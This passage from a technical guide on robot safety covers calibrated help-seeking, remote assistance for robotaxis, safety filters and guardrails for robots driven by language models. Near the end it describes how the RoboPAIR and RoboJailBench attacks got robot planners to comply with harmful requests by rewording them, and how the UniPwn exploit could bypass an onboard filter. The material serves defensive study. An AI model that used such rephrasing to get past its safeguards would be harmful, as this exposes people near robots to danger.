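With 99 examples and a 10 per cent allowance, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The robot then keeps plans with a probability of at least 0.30. In this invented example, the hospital has two patients called Mrs Khan, in beds 4 and 7:

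| Plan | "Take the tray to bed 4" | "Take the tray to Mrs Khan" |
|---|---|---|
| Bed 4 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Bed 7 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Kitchen | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Nurses' station | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Plans kept | Bed 4 | Beds 4 and 7 |
| Result | The robot goes to bed 4 | The robot asks which Mrs Khan |

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the robot keeps the correct plan. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but with a worse model the robot has to ask for help more often.

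The 90 per cent is an average over possible sets of examples. With any particular set of 99 examples, the true figure typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds with 99 per cent confidence. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

The guarantee also covers all requests together, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose it asks for help on 60 of 100 requests and acts alone on the other 40. All ten permitted errors could fall among those 40, so a quarter of its unaided actions could be wrong. A developer who cares most about unaided actions should measure their error rate separately.

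#### Results on real robots

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Tasks on which the robot asked | Tasks completed if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out correct plans. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot always carries out correct plans successfully, that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, and that people answer its questions correctly. The robots also asked for a lot of help, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately chosen ambiguous requests. With a simpler rule that produced the same share of correct plans, the robots asked even more often, on every sorting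 task and on 81 per cent of the kitchen tasks.

#### Long tasks and changing conditions

A 90 per cent guarantee for each step is too weak for a long task. If errors at different steps were independent, a five-step task would succeed only 59 per cent of the time. In the sorting test, Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct plan at any step. The same threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

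The counting argument fails when new cases do not resemble the examples. For instance, a robot calibrated on weekday requests may receive quite different ones at night. SAFE also uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold, using successful runs to limit false alarms. On new tasks, its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of Gu and colleagues' five sets of tests and exceeded it in the other three.

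VLA-TuG uses a stricter procedure that tests many thresholds and accepts only those that satisfy limits on both false alarms and missed failures. If no threshold passes, it reports that the detector cannot meet the requirement. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure in 14 simulated runs with different training and test tasks. It found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of them, depending on the limits. In the others, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of the runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for the usual methods, so the guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

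Calibration also needs enough data. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs at a time on the real arm, too few to certify both limits. Seligmann and colleagues had 20. At a 5 per cent allowance, their rule then sets the threshold at the largest of the 20 scores, so one odd run can raise it for all later runs. They blame such outliers for some of their low detection rates. Used alone, their distance signal caught only 7 per cent of failures on the blocks task with X-VLA, and 3 per cent with π₀.₅.

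### Fallbacks, and why stopping can be dangerous

| Fallback | When it helps | When it adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The machine needs more time or more readings | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Stop on the spot | Someone may be in front of the machine or under it | The machine blocks a lane or a fire door, or has to move to keep its balance |
| Pull over or move aside | The machine can still detect what is around it | The fault that triggered the fallback also hides someone in the way |
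| Go back the way it came | The route was clear a moment ago | Someone has stepped in behind |
| Ask a person | The machine can wait safely | The connection fails, or many machines ask at once |

The right choice depends on what has failed. A car should not pull over blindly when its perception may be unreliable, as the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian did. If the only problem is an unclear road sign, the car can pull over safely, which is usually better than stopping in a lane. Developers can work out these cases during the hazard assessment, because the car will have little time to do so in traffic.

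Time is shortest for a robot that balances. If its motors stop correcting its posture, a small lean θ₀ grows roughly as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the robot's centre of mass above its feet. With h at 0.9 metres, a lean of one degree becomes 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. No remote operator can respond that fast, so the robot has to keep its balance controller running while it steps into a stable stance or lowers itself to the floor. That controller must therefore keep working when the VLA fails. A stationary arm has an easier task and can usually just hold its position, unless it is holding something hot over somebody's hand.

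### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies employ remote staff whom a car can contact when it is uncertain. Their powers differ between companies. Waymo's staff advise the car, which can reject their suggestions, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In rare cases they could move a stopped car, but Waymo told the US Congress that they had never done so on American roads. Tesla is the only company that says it lets remote staff control the vehicle, according to Hawkins's *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (2026).

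A slow connection matters more when a remote person drives the car than when they only advise it. At 50 kilometres an hour, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance if the remote person is driving. If the person only answers a question while the car controls its own movement, the same delay just lengthens the wait. Bad advice can still cause harm if the car accepts it.

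In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, according to his office's report. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much a fleet's safety record depends on people, or how many staff a larger fleet would need.

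The inquiry also found that connection delays varied between companies, and that each had set its own limit. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. In a letter of 31 March 2026, the office urged the road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

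### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off as many as 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in the article, one car stopped because it could not detect traffic lights.

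Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm its choice. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that the delayed answers added to congestion on some streets.

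This account is plausible and fits the videos of cars waiting in the road, but it comes from Waymo itself, and the figure of 7,000 crossings does not show how many cars stalled or for how long. If the account is right, the cars mostly had the correct rule, and the failure came from a precaution that worked for one car at a time but not for many at once.

For example, suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each request help once an hour, and 12 staff who take 30 seconds to answer each request. The staff can answer 24 requests a minute and receive about 17, so waits are usually short. If a power cut then makes 300 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits 12 and a half minutes. The staffing is adequate only when the cars' problems are independent, rather than sharing a cause such as a power cut.

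During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later began a fleet-wide software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, so a car may not need to send a separate query about each dark signal.

A company could also apply one answer from staff to every car facing the same problem, although a wrong answer would then affect all of them. The car needs a default action for when staff still haven't answered within a set time. Pulling over would clear the lane, but the car may not find space to do so. Crossing the junction as a four-way stop would keep traffic moving, but the car would be going ahead without confirmation in the cases where it was least sure.

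## Limiting movement with an independent safety filter

Asking for help only works when the machine detects its own uncertainty, and a planner can be confident and wrong. A safety filter overrides any command that would take the machine out of a set of safe states, however confident the planner is. The planner can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, as long as the filter is simple enough for engineers to analyse.

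The simplest filter for the hospital delivery robot would brake whenever an obstacle comes within stopping distance. Suppose the developer has improved the robot so that it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From 1.5 metres a second it then needs

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 metres

Now suppose the perception system places a patient half a metre too far away. The filter starts to brake at a reading of 0.86 metres, when the patient is really 0.36 metres ahead. The robot covers 0.30 metres before the brakes act, leaving 0.06 metres for braking, and it hits the patient at √(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.06), or about 1.4 metres a second. The filter worked as designed but barely slowed the robot. Starting to brake half a metre earlier would prevent this collision, but the robot would then stop for people it could safely have passed.

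### Simplex: an advanced controller and a backup

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple backup controller that engineers understand thoroughly. A decision module lets the advanced controller's command through only if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

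For the delivery robot, the backup could be full braking. The module has to allow for the time until its next check. If it checks ten times a second, the robot travels up to 0.15 metres between checks, so the module should switch at 1.01 metres rather than 0.86. It also needs a stricter condition for handing control back, or the robot will jerk between the two controllers.

Engineers only need to prove that the backup works from every state in which the module might switch to it, and that the module switches in time. They can replace the planner without repeating the proof. But the machine needs a backup that is safe on its own, and an aircraft in flight cannot use braking for this.

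### Control barrier functions

Full braking is a crude response for an arm that works among crockery all day. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive in safe states, zero at their boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive number that determines how fast the machine may use up its margin. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition requires ḣ to be zero or positive, and the machine cannot cross. A machine that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

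Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to the planner's:

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

If a gripper has 10 centimetres of margin from a vase and α is 1 per second, it may approach the vase at no more than 0.1 metres a second. Suppose the planner commands 0.3 metres a second towards the vase and 0.4 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the vase to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.4, so the gripper moves past the vase.

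Engineers have to match α to the motors and brakes. Let h be the delivery robot's distance from a person minus half a metre. With α at 1, the robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. Staying within this falling limit requires braking at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared. With α at 2, the robot could keep its full speed until it was 1.25 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 3 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can supply. No braking the robot could achieve would satisfy the condition, so the proof would no longer apply.

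The calculation also covers only the present moment, so an arm whose goal lies directly behind the vase can get stuck in front of it.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works out in advance every state from which a failure has become unavoidable. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, gives the equation for a machine that acts in steps:

V(s) = min { l(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

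Here l(s) is the present safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest wall, and f(s, a) is the state that follows if the machine takes action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A delivery robot 0.5 metres from a wall has a positive margin, but at 1.5 metres a second it needs 0.56 metres to stop, so V is negative and a collision is certain. The filter does not override the planner while V stays above a small threshold. Otherwise, it takes the action that leads to the highest V.

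A fuller version of the equation includes disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a person walking towards the robot, and assumes the worst one within stated bounds at every moment. V is hard to compute because the standard method calculates it at every point on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a robot described by its position and heading needs a million grid points, while an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸. For machines with that many variables, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, but the proof of safety then no longer holds.

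### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road, a car that assumed the worst possible behaviour from everyone else could never leave its parking space. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017 as a set of reasonable assumptions instead. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

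The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula supposes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car keeps accelerating at a for its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 metres per second squared and the two braking rates 4 and 8, the gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = about 40 metres

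or two seconds of driving. If the gap shrinks below this, the rear car must brake. Other rules cover the distance to cars alongside, right of way, and places where a pedestrian could be out of view.

The proof shows that road users will not collide if they all follow the rules. If somebody breaks them, a car that complies can still be hit, but it will not have caused the crash. The required gap depends heavily on the figures used in the formula. On a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the gap rises to 59 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car would need 65 metres, which the formula does not allow for because it assumes the front car will travel some distance while braking. More cautious assumptions give larger gaps, which other drivers will fill. The formula cannot determine how much caution is reasonable, so regulators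 have to decide.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | When to choose it | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Nobody can analyse the planner, but a dependable backup exists | The backup works from every state where the switch can happen, and a fault in the planner cannot disable the switch |
| Control barrier function | The machine needs small, frequent corrections, as an arm does among obstacles | Obstacle positions and the model of motion are accurate, and the motors can carry out the corrected command |
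| Reachability analysis | Momentum or disturbances matter, and a few variables describe the machine | The disturbances stay within their bounds, and the grid is fine enough |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The machine shares a road with drivers who follow known rules | Measured speeds and gaps are right, and everyone's braking and acceleration stay within the limits |

Engineers can also combine the methods, for example by using reachability analysis to find the point at which a Simplex module must switch. All four proofs depend on accurate perception.

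### Distance and force limits for industrial robots

Factories have used simpler limits for years. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification now incorporated into ISO 10218:2025, offers two main ways to let people work near a moving robot arm. Either the robot stops before anyone can touch it, or it moves gently enough that contact does no harm.

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop if a person comes closer than

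S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c

where v_h is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second, v_r the robot's speed, t_r its reaction time, t_s its stopping time and b its braking distance. The allowance c covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it. An arm moving at 1 metre a second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, over 15 centimetres, needs 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 metres. With an allowance of 20 centimetres, the total is 1.09 metres. More than half of it comes from the person's movement, so better brakes help mainly by shortening the time in which the person keeps walking.

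People who hand parts to a robot have to come closer than that, so the alternative limits force and pressure. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons when the robot clamps a person against something, and twice that for a brief impact. Engineers convert the impact limit into a speed by treating the body as a spring of stiffness k:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the arm's effective mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 280/√200,000, or about 0.63 metres a second. The specification limits pressure separately because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. An arm that meets the force limit with a rounded gripper can exceed the pressure limit when it holds a screwdriver.

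The pressure limits come from pain measurements. In a project for DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association, researchers pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers and recorded the lowest pressure each person found painful. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* reports that the volunteers sat or stood fixed in a test frame at the University of Mainz. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury.

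The evidence for the force limits is weaker. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, most of the specification's limits are preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. The paper reports new limits measured on volunteers. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, used a pendulum to test impacts and a pressing device to test clamping, and ran a pilot study on the onset of injury as well as pain. According to its slides, the rules did not allow any impact to the head or neck.

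The Mainz volunteers were between 18 and 66 years old. They represent factory workers fairly well but not hospital patients, so the developer of the delivery robot could not simply apply the same limits to children or to frail people in their eighties.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

A VLA outputs movements without listing the obstacles, so a filter needs its own description of the scene. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS. It works as follows:

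1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras convert it into a cloud of points.
3. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. A control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart by adjusting the VLA's commands.

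The adjustment takes about 0.36 milliseconds and requires no retraining of the VLA. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with a VLA called π₀.₅ on SafeLIBERO, their version of the LIBERO simulator with everyday objects placed in the robot's way. Across 1,600 runs, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way, but on long tasks it fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

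The researchers proved that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 31 per cent of runs. The proof assumes that the vision-language model names the right object and that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In practice, the model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector located the object incorrectly, or the software discarded points that belonged to it. The proof also covers only the hand, so the rest of the arm could hit things too.

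*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The filter divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between. It uses this function as h and applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

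They ran both filters on SafeLIBERO with the same VLA and counted collisions more strictly. They also gave AEGIS the identity of the obstacle, which removed one of its sources of error.

| Share of 1,600 simulated runs | No filter | AEGIS | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

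VLPSA had collisions in a third as many runs as AEGIS, but completed about the same number of tasks without a collision. Its other failures were mostly unfinished tasks. The two filters are about equally useful if a collision means a broken cup, but VLPSA is clearly better if it means a burned hand. Much of VLPSA's advantage came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, the share of runs without collisions dropped to 76.7 per cent.

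The filter still did not prevent every collision. It cannot avoid an obstacle that no sensor has detected, and its model of the held object is wrong if the object slips in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of the other collisions to how the simulator handles contact.

#### Tests on real arms

Hu and colleagues tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm with two tasks and two arrangements of obstacles. The VLA hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but Hu and colleagues published a video rather than success rates. Wilkinson and colleagues also used a Franka arm, which moved a banana to a bowl through clutter. In one continuous trial, the arm finished the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. The VLA issued new plans 10 times a second, the obstacle function updated 40 times a second, and the filter ran 150 times a second.

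These demonstrations show that the software can keep up on real hardware, but they do not establish a failure rate. The second set-up needed two lidars and two stereo cameras around one small table. Even with these sensors, a fast enough obstacle will be ahead of its position in the map or will require the arm to dodge faster than its motors allow. The software also erases the area around the banana from the obstacle map so that the arm can grasp it, and this could erase a hand reaching for the banana at the same moment.

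Two other papers extend these filters to moving obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's attention to distinguish the object the robot is reaching for from the obstacles, and updates this distinction at every step. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several parts of the arm and adds a benchmark with moving hazards.

#### When the filter confuses the planner

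A filter also changes what the VLA's camera records next. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that rarely appeared in the training examples. The arm avoided the collision, but the VLA then behaved erratically and never reached its goal. This is the compounding error of imitation learning, except that the filter causes the first deviation. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce the problem by treating the VLA's plan as a path to return to, instead of correcting each action separately. In their tests, the arm still got stuck when the VLA kept reaching for something that the filter prevented it from touching.

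*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes fixing this by training the VLA on demonstrations varied enough to include the situations a filter creates. In any case, developers should test the VLA and the filter together, because testing each one alone doesn't predict how they will behave together.

### Filters learned from images

A barrier function based on distance can keep an arm away from a bag of sweets, but it cannot stop the arm from spilling them, because nobody has a practical formula for when sweets fall out of a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learned every part of the reachability calculation from camera images in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their "latent" safety filter uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after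 an action. A second network learns from labelled images which states count as failures. The researchers then estimate V by trying out actions inside the world model, so the robot does not have to spill anything while learning to avoid spills.

In one simulation, a robot had to pull a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In an example run, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the failure detector responded at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent.

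The researchers trained the filter for a real Franka arm on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which a person deliberately picked up the bag badly and spilled sweets. A controller that had learned a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs alone and in 4 of 15 with the filter. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8 to 55 per cent. The filter made no difference with a competent controller, as a developer would want.

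The same filter worked on bags of other colours from the same brand but failed to prevent spills from two bags of stiffer material from another brand. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the failure detector and V can all be wrong. The images may also not show the danger, as when a hot pan looks exactly like a cold one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines the assumption that hazards are visible.

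*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that treats high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard and steers the robot back towards familiar situations. Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty threshold. The filter worked in simulation and on a Franka arm. It should help more with accidental errors than with attacks. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker who corrupts a world model can make it confidently predict that a dangerous action is safe.

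Filter designs also differ in how often they block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three filters, each adjusted to miss the same share of hazards. Two relied on the planner's compressed images, which often represented safe and dangerous situations with nearly the same numbers. The third had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, and blocked about half as many safe actions.

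Developers would like to state each new constraint in words instead of training a new filter for it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that work this way. When the filters worked from images, collision rates were still 46 to 72 per cent on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. The filters did better when the simulator gave them the obstacles' exact positions, so most of the difficulty lies in perception.

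Li's thesis takes a more modest approach for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot. The filter changes only the forward, sideways and turning speeds, and leaves balance to the robot's existing controller. In simulation, the robot collided least often when the filter combined camera and lidar data. Li then fine-tuned the filters on recordings from the real robot and had the robot walk around a bin.

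On present evidence, a learned filter is a reasonable addition for hazards that no formula describes. It should not replace a distance-based filter where a formula exists.

### Automatic overrides in real use

No safety filter for vision-language-action (VLA) models has a record of real-world use yet. Cars and fighter aircraft have had automatic overrides for years, but these override a human driver or pilot rather than a learned planner.

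#### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not responded. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they compared relevant crashes, such as running into the car in front, with crashes that automatic braking could not have prevented. If cars without the system had 100 relevant crashes for every 100 other crashes, and cars with it had 50, the estimated reduction would be 50 per cent.

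| Crash type | All crashes studied | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle in front | −49.1% | −55.3% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle | −8.5% | −7.9% |

Newer generations of the system reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 53 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for older ones. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a separate analysis that, unlike the first, used mileage found a 50 per cent reduction, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

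PARTS had data on whether a car was built with automatic braking but not on whether it was switched on at the time of the crash, so the effect of a working system may be larger than these figures. But every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit may have come from drivers who heard the warning and braked. Results for lane-keeping suggest that automatic intervention itself matters. Cars that only warned of drifting out of the lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road, while those that also steered had 5.3 per cent fewer.

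Braking when a collision is imminent prevented about half of crashes with a car ahead, but only about a twelfth of crashes with pedestrians. Pedestrians are smaller than cars, reflect radar less well, tend to move less predictably and may step out inside the stopping distance. The benefit of an override therefore depends on the hazard as much as on the override, and developers should not assume that success with one type of obstacle carries over to another.

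#### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Pilots of fast jets sometimes black out or become disoriented. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happened when pilots flew undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. This is a Simplex arrangement with the pilot as the advanced controller.

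Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) adds three F-22s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes only one of those saves as completely confirmed. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026.

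Confirmed saves are unusually direct evidence, because in each one the aircraft was heading for the ground and the pilot was not pulling up. The counts don't give a success rate, though, because they leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and times when it pulled up for no reason. Needless pull-ups matter in combat, and pilots would want to switch the system off if it interrupted them often. One of the design rules listed by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when necessary to avoid hitting the ground.

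Preventing crashes into the ground also suits a safety filter well. The ground does not move, the map exists in advance, and engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls. A kitchen robot has none of these advantages, so the F-16's record is stronger evidence for using an independent filter in general than for any particular filter for a VLA.

### Protecting the filter from the main computer

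A filter that runs on the main computer fails if an intruder takes over that computer. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a vulnerability that allowed such a takeover in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid and the Go2 robot dog. The robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. They all shared the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who had extracted the keys from one robot could connect to any other within range. The software then inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could write instructions into either one and the robot would run them with full administrator rights. A compromised robot could then infect others nearby. Unitree announced fixes later that month.

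Li's filter for the G1 runs on a separate computer, which sends the corrected speeds to the robot's own walking controller. An intruder with administrator rights on the robot could bypass the filter by sending speeds directly to that controller. They could also override a stop button that only sends a message to the main computer.

Feng and colleagues call for hardware safeguards for this reason. In the delivery robot, a small safety controller could protect the second lidar's power cut-off as follows:

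- The controller has its own processor and no wireless connection. Staff can change its software only with a cable and a key.
- The main computer cannot power the wheels except through the circuit that the controller switches.
- The controller takes distances only from the second lidar, and speeds from its own wheel sensors. If it accepted an obstacle map from the main computer, an intruder could send it an empty one.
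- The 1.5 metre-a-second limit is part of its own software, and it ignores requests to raise it.
- The stop button breaks the power circuit itself. The circuit also opens if a wire breaks or the safety controller stops sending its regular signal.

The main computer can still send the safety controller a command to stop the robot, but not one to continue. An intruder can therefore disable the robot, which is a hazard in an evacuation, but cannot make it drive into anyone the second lidar detects.

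Isolating the filter limits what it can do. A small controller can compare distances and speeds, but AEGIS needs a vision-language model, VLPSA needs a powerful graphics processor, and both need software too large to verify to the same standard. A developer can run such a filter on the main computer to prevent everyday accidents and use the isolated controller to enforce the few limits that must hold even during an attack. Neither would stop the robot from delivering the wrong medicine at a safe speed, so the robot's written plans need their own checks.

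A humanoid would fall if the circuit opened, so its isolated hardware must also include a balance controller, the sensors the controller uses, and enough battery power to lower the robot to the floor.

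## Checking the instructions and plans of robots run by language models

A filter that checks only distances and speeds would let the hospital delivery robot park across a fire exit, as long as it drove there slowly and touched nobody. Preventing this takes a guardrail, which has to catch the language model's ordinary mistakes as well as jailbreaks.

### Why chatbot defences miss dangerous commands

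A robot's developer could start with defences designed for chatbots. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as improbable. For a request of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability of word i given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Some jailbreaks add a string of nonsense that a program has optimised against the model, and each word of it might have a probability of only 1 in 5,000. The filter catches these easily. But "wait by the double doors" is an ordinary phrase with a low perplexity, and nothing in it reveals that the doors are a fire exit.

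SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. An attack that relies on optimised nonsense text usually stops working after a few changes. The request about the doors keeps its meaning despite the changes, so most copies lead to the same plan.

Developers also train language models on examples of requests to refuse. This works well against plainly worded requests. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a robot planner built on GPT-4o refused about 99 per cent of these, but only 8 per cent after an attack program called RoboPAIR had rewritten them. RoboPAIR uses a language model to keep revising a request until the target complies.

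Refusal examples also cannot show whether a robot should obey a command that is safe in one place and dangerous in another, as Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*.

In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmless-sounding wording helps an attacker. They showed Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model 590 still images, each with an instruction, and asked whether it would go ahead. When an attack program rephrased harmful instructions to sound ordinary, the model agreed to 76 per cent of them, averaged over six sets of images. Adding a published safety prompt to the model's input reduced this only to 72 per cent. The same prompt worked better against requests placed in a made-up context, where agreement fell from 22 to 9 per cent.

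### Choosing what to check, and how

A guardrail can act at three points:

| What it checks | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The request, before planning | Stops a harmful task soonest | Cannot detect harm that only appears in the steps of the plan |
| The finished plan | Covers the combined effect of all the steps | Has to wait for the planner, and the scene may change afterwards |
| Each action, just before the robot takes it | Uses the latest information about the scene | The robot may already have done part of the task |

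Checking a robot's actions one at a time can create a hazard. If a guardrail blocks the fifth step of a cooking task, the robot may already have turned on the hob in the fourth.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six guardrails. AgentSpec checks each action against hand-written rules, which takes almost no time but requires somebody to think of every rule. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers that can check either the request or the plan, and they can recognise hazards that no rule mentions. MADRA has several language models debate whether a request is dangerous. RoboGuard and RoboSafe use a language model to write rules for the current situation, and ordinary software then enforces them.

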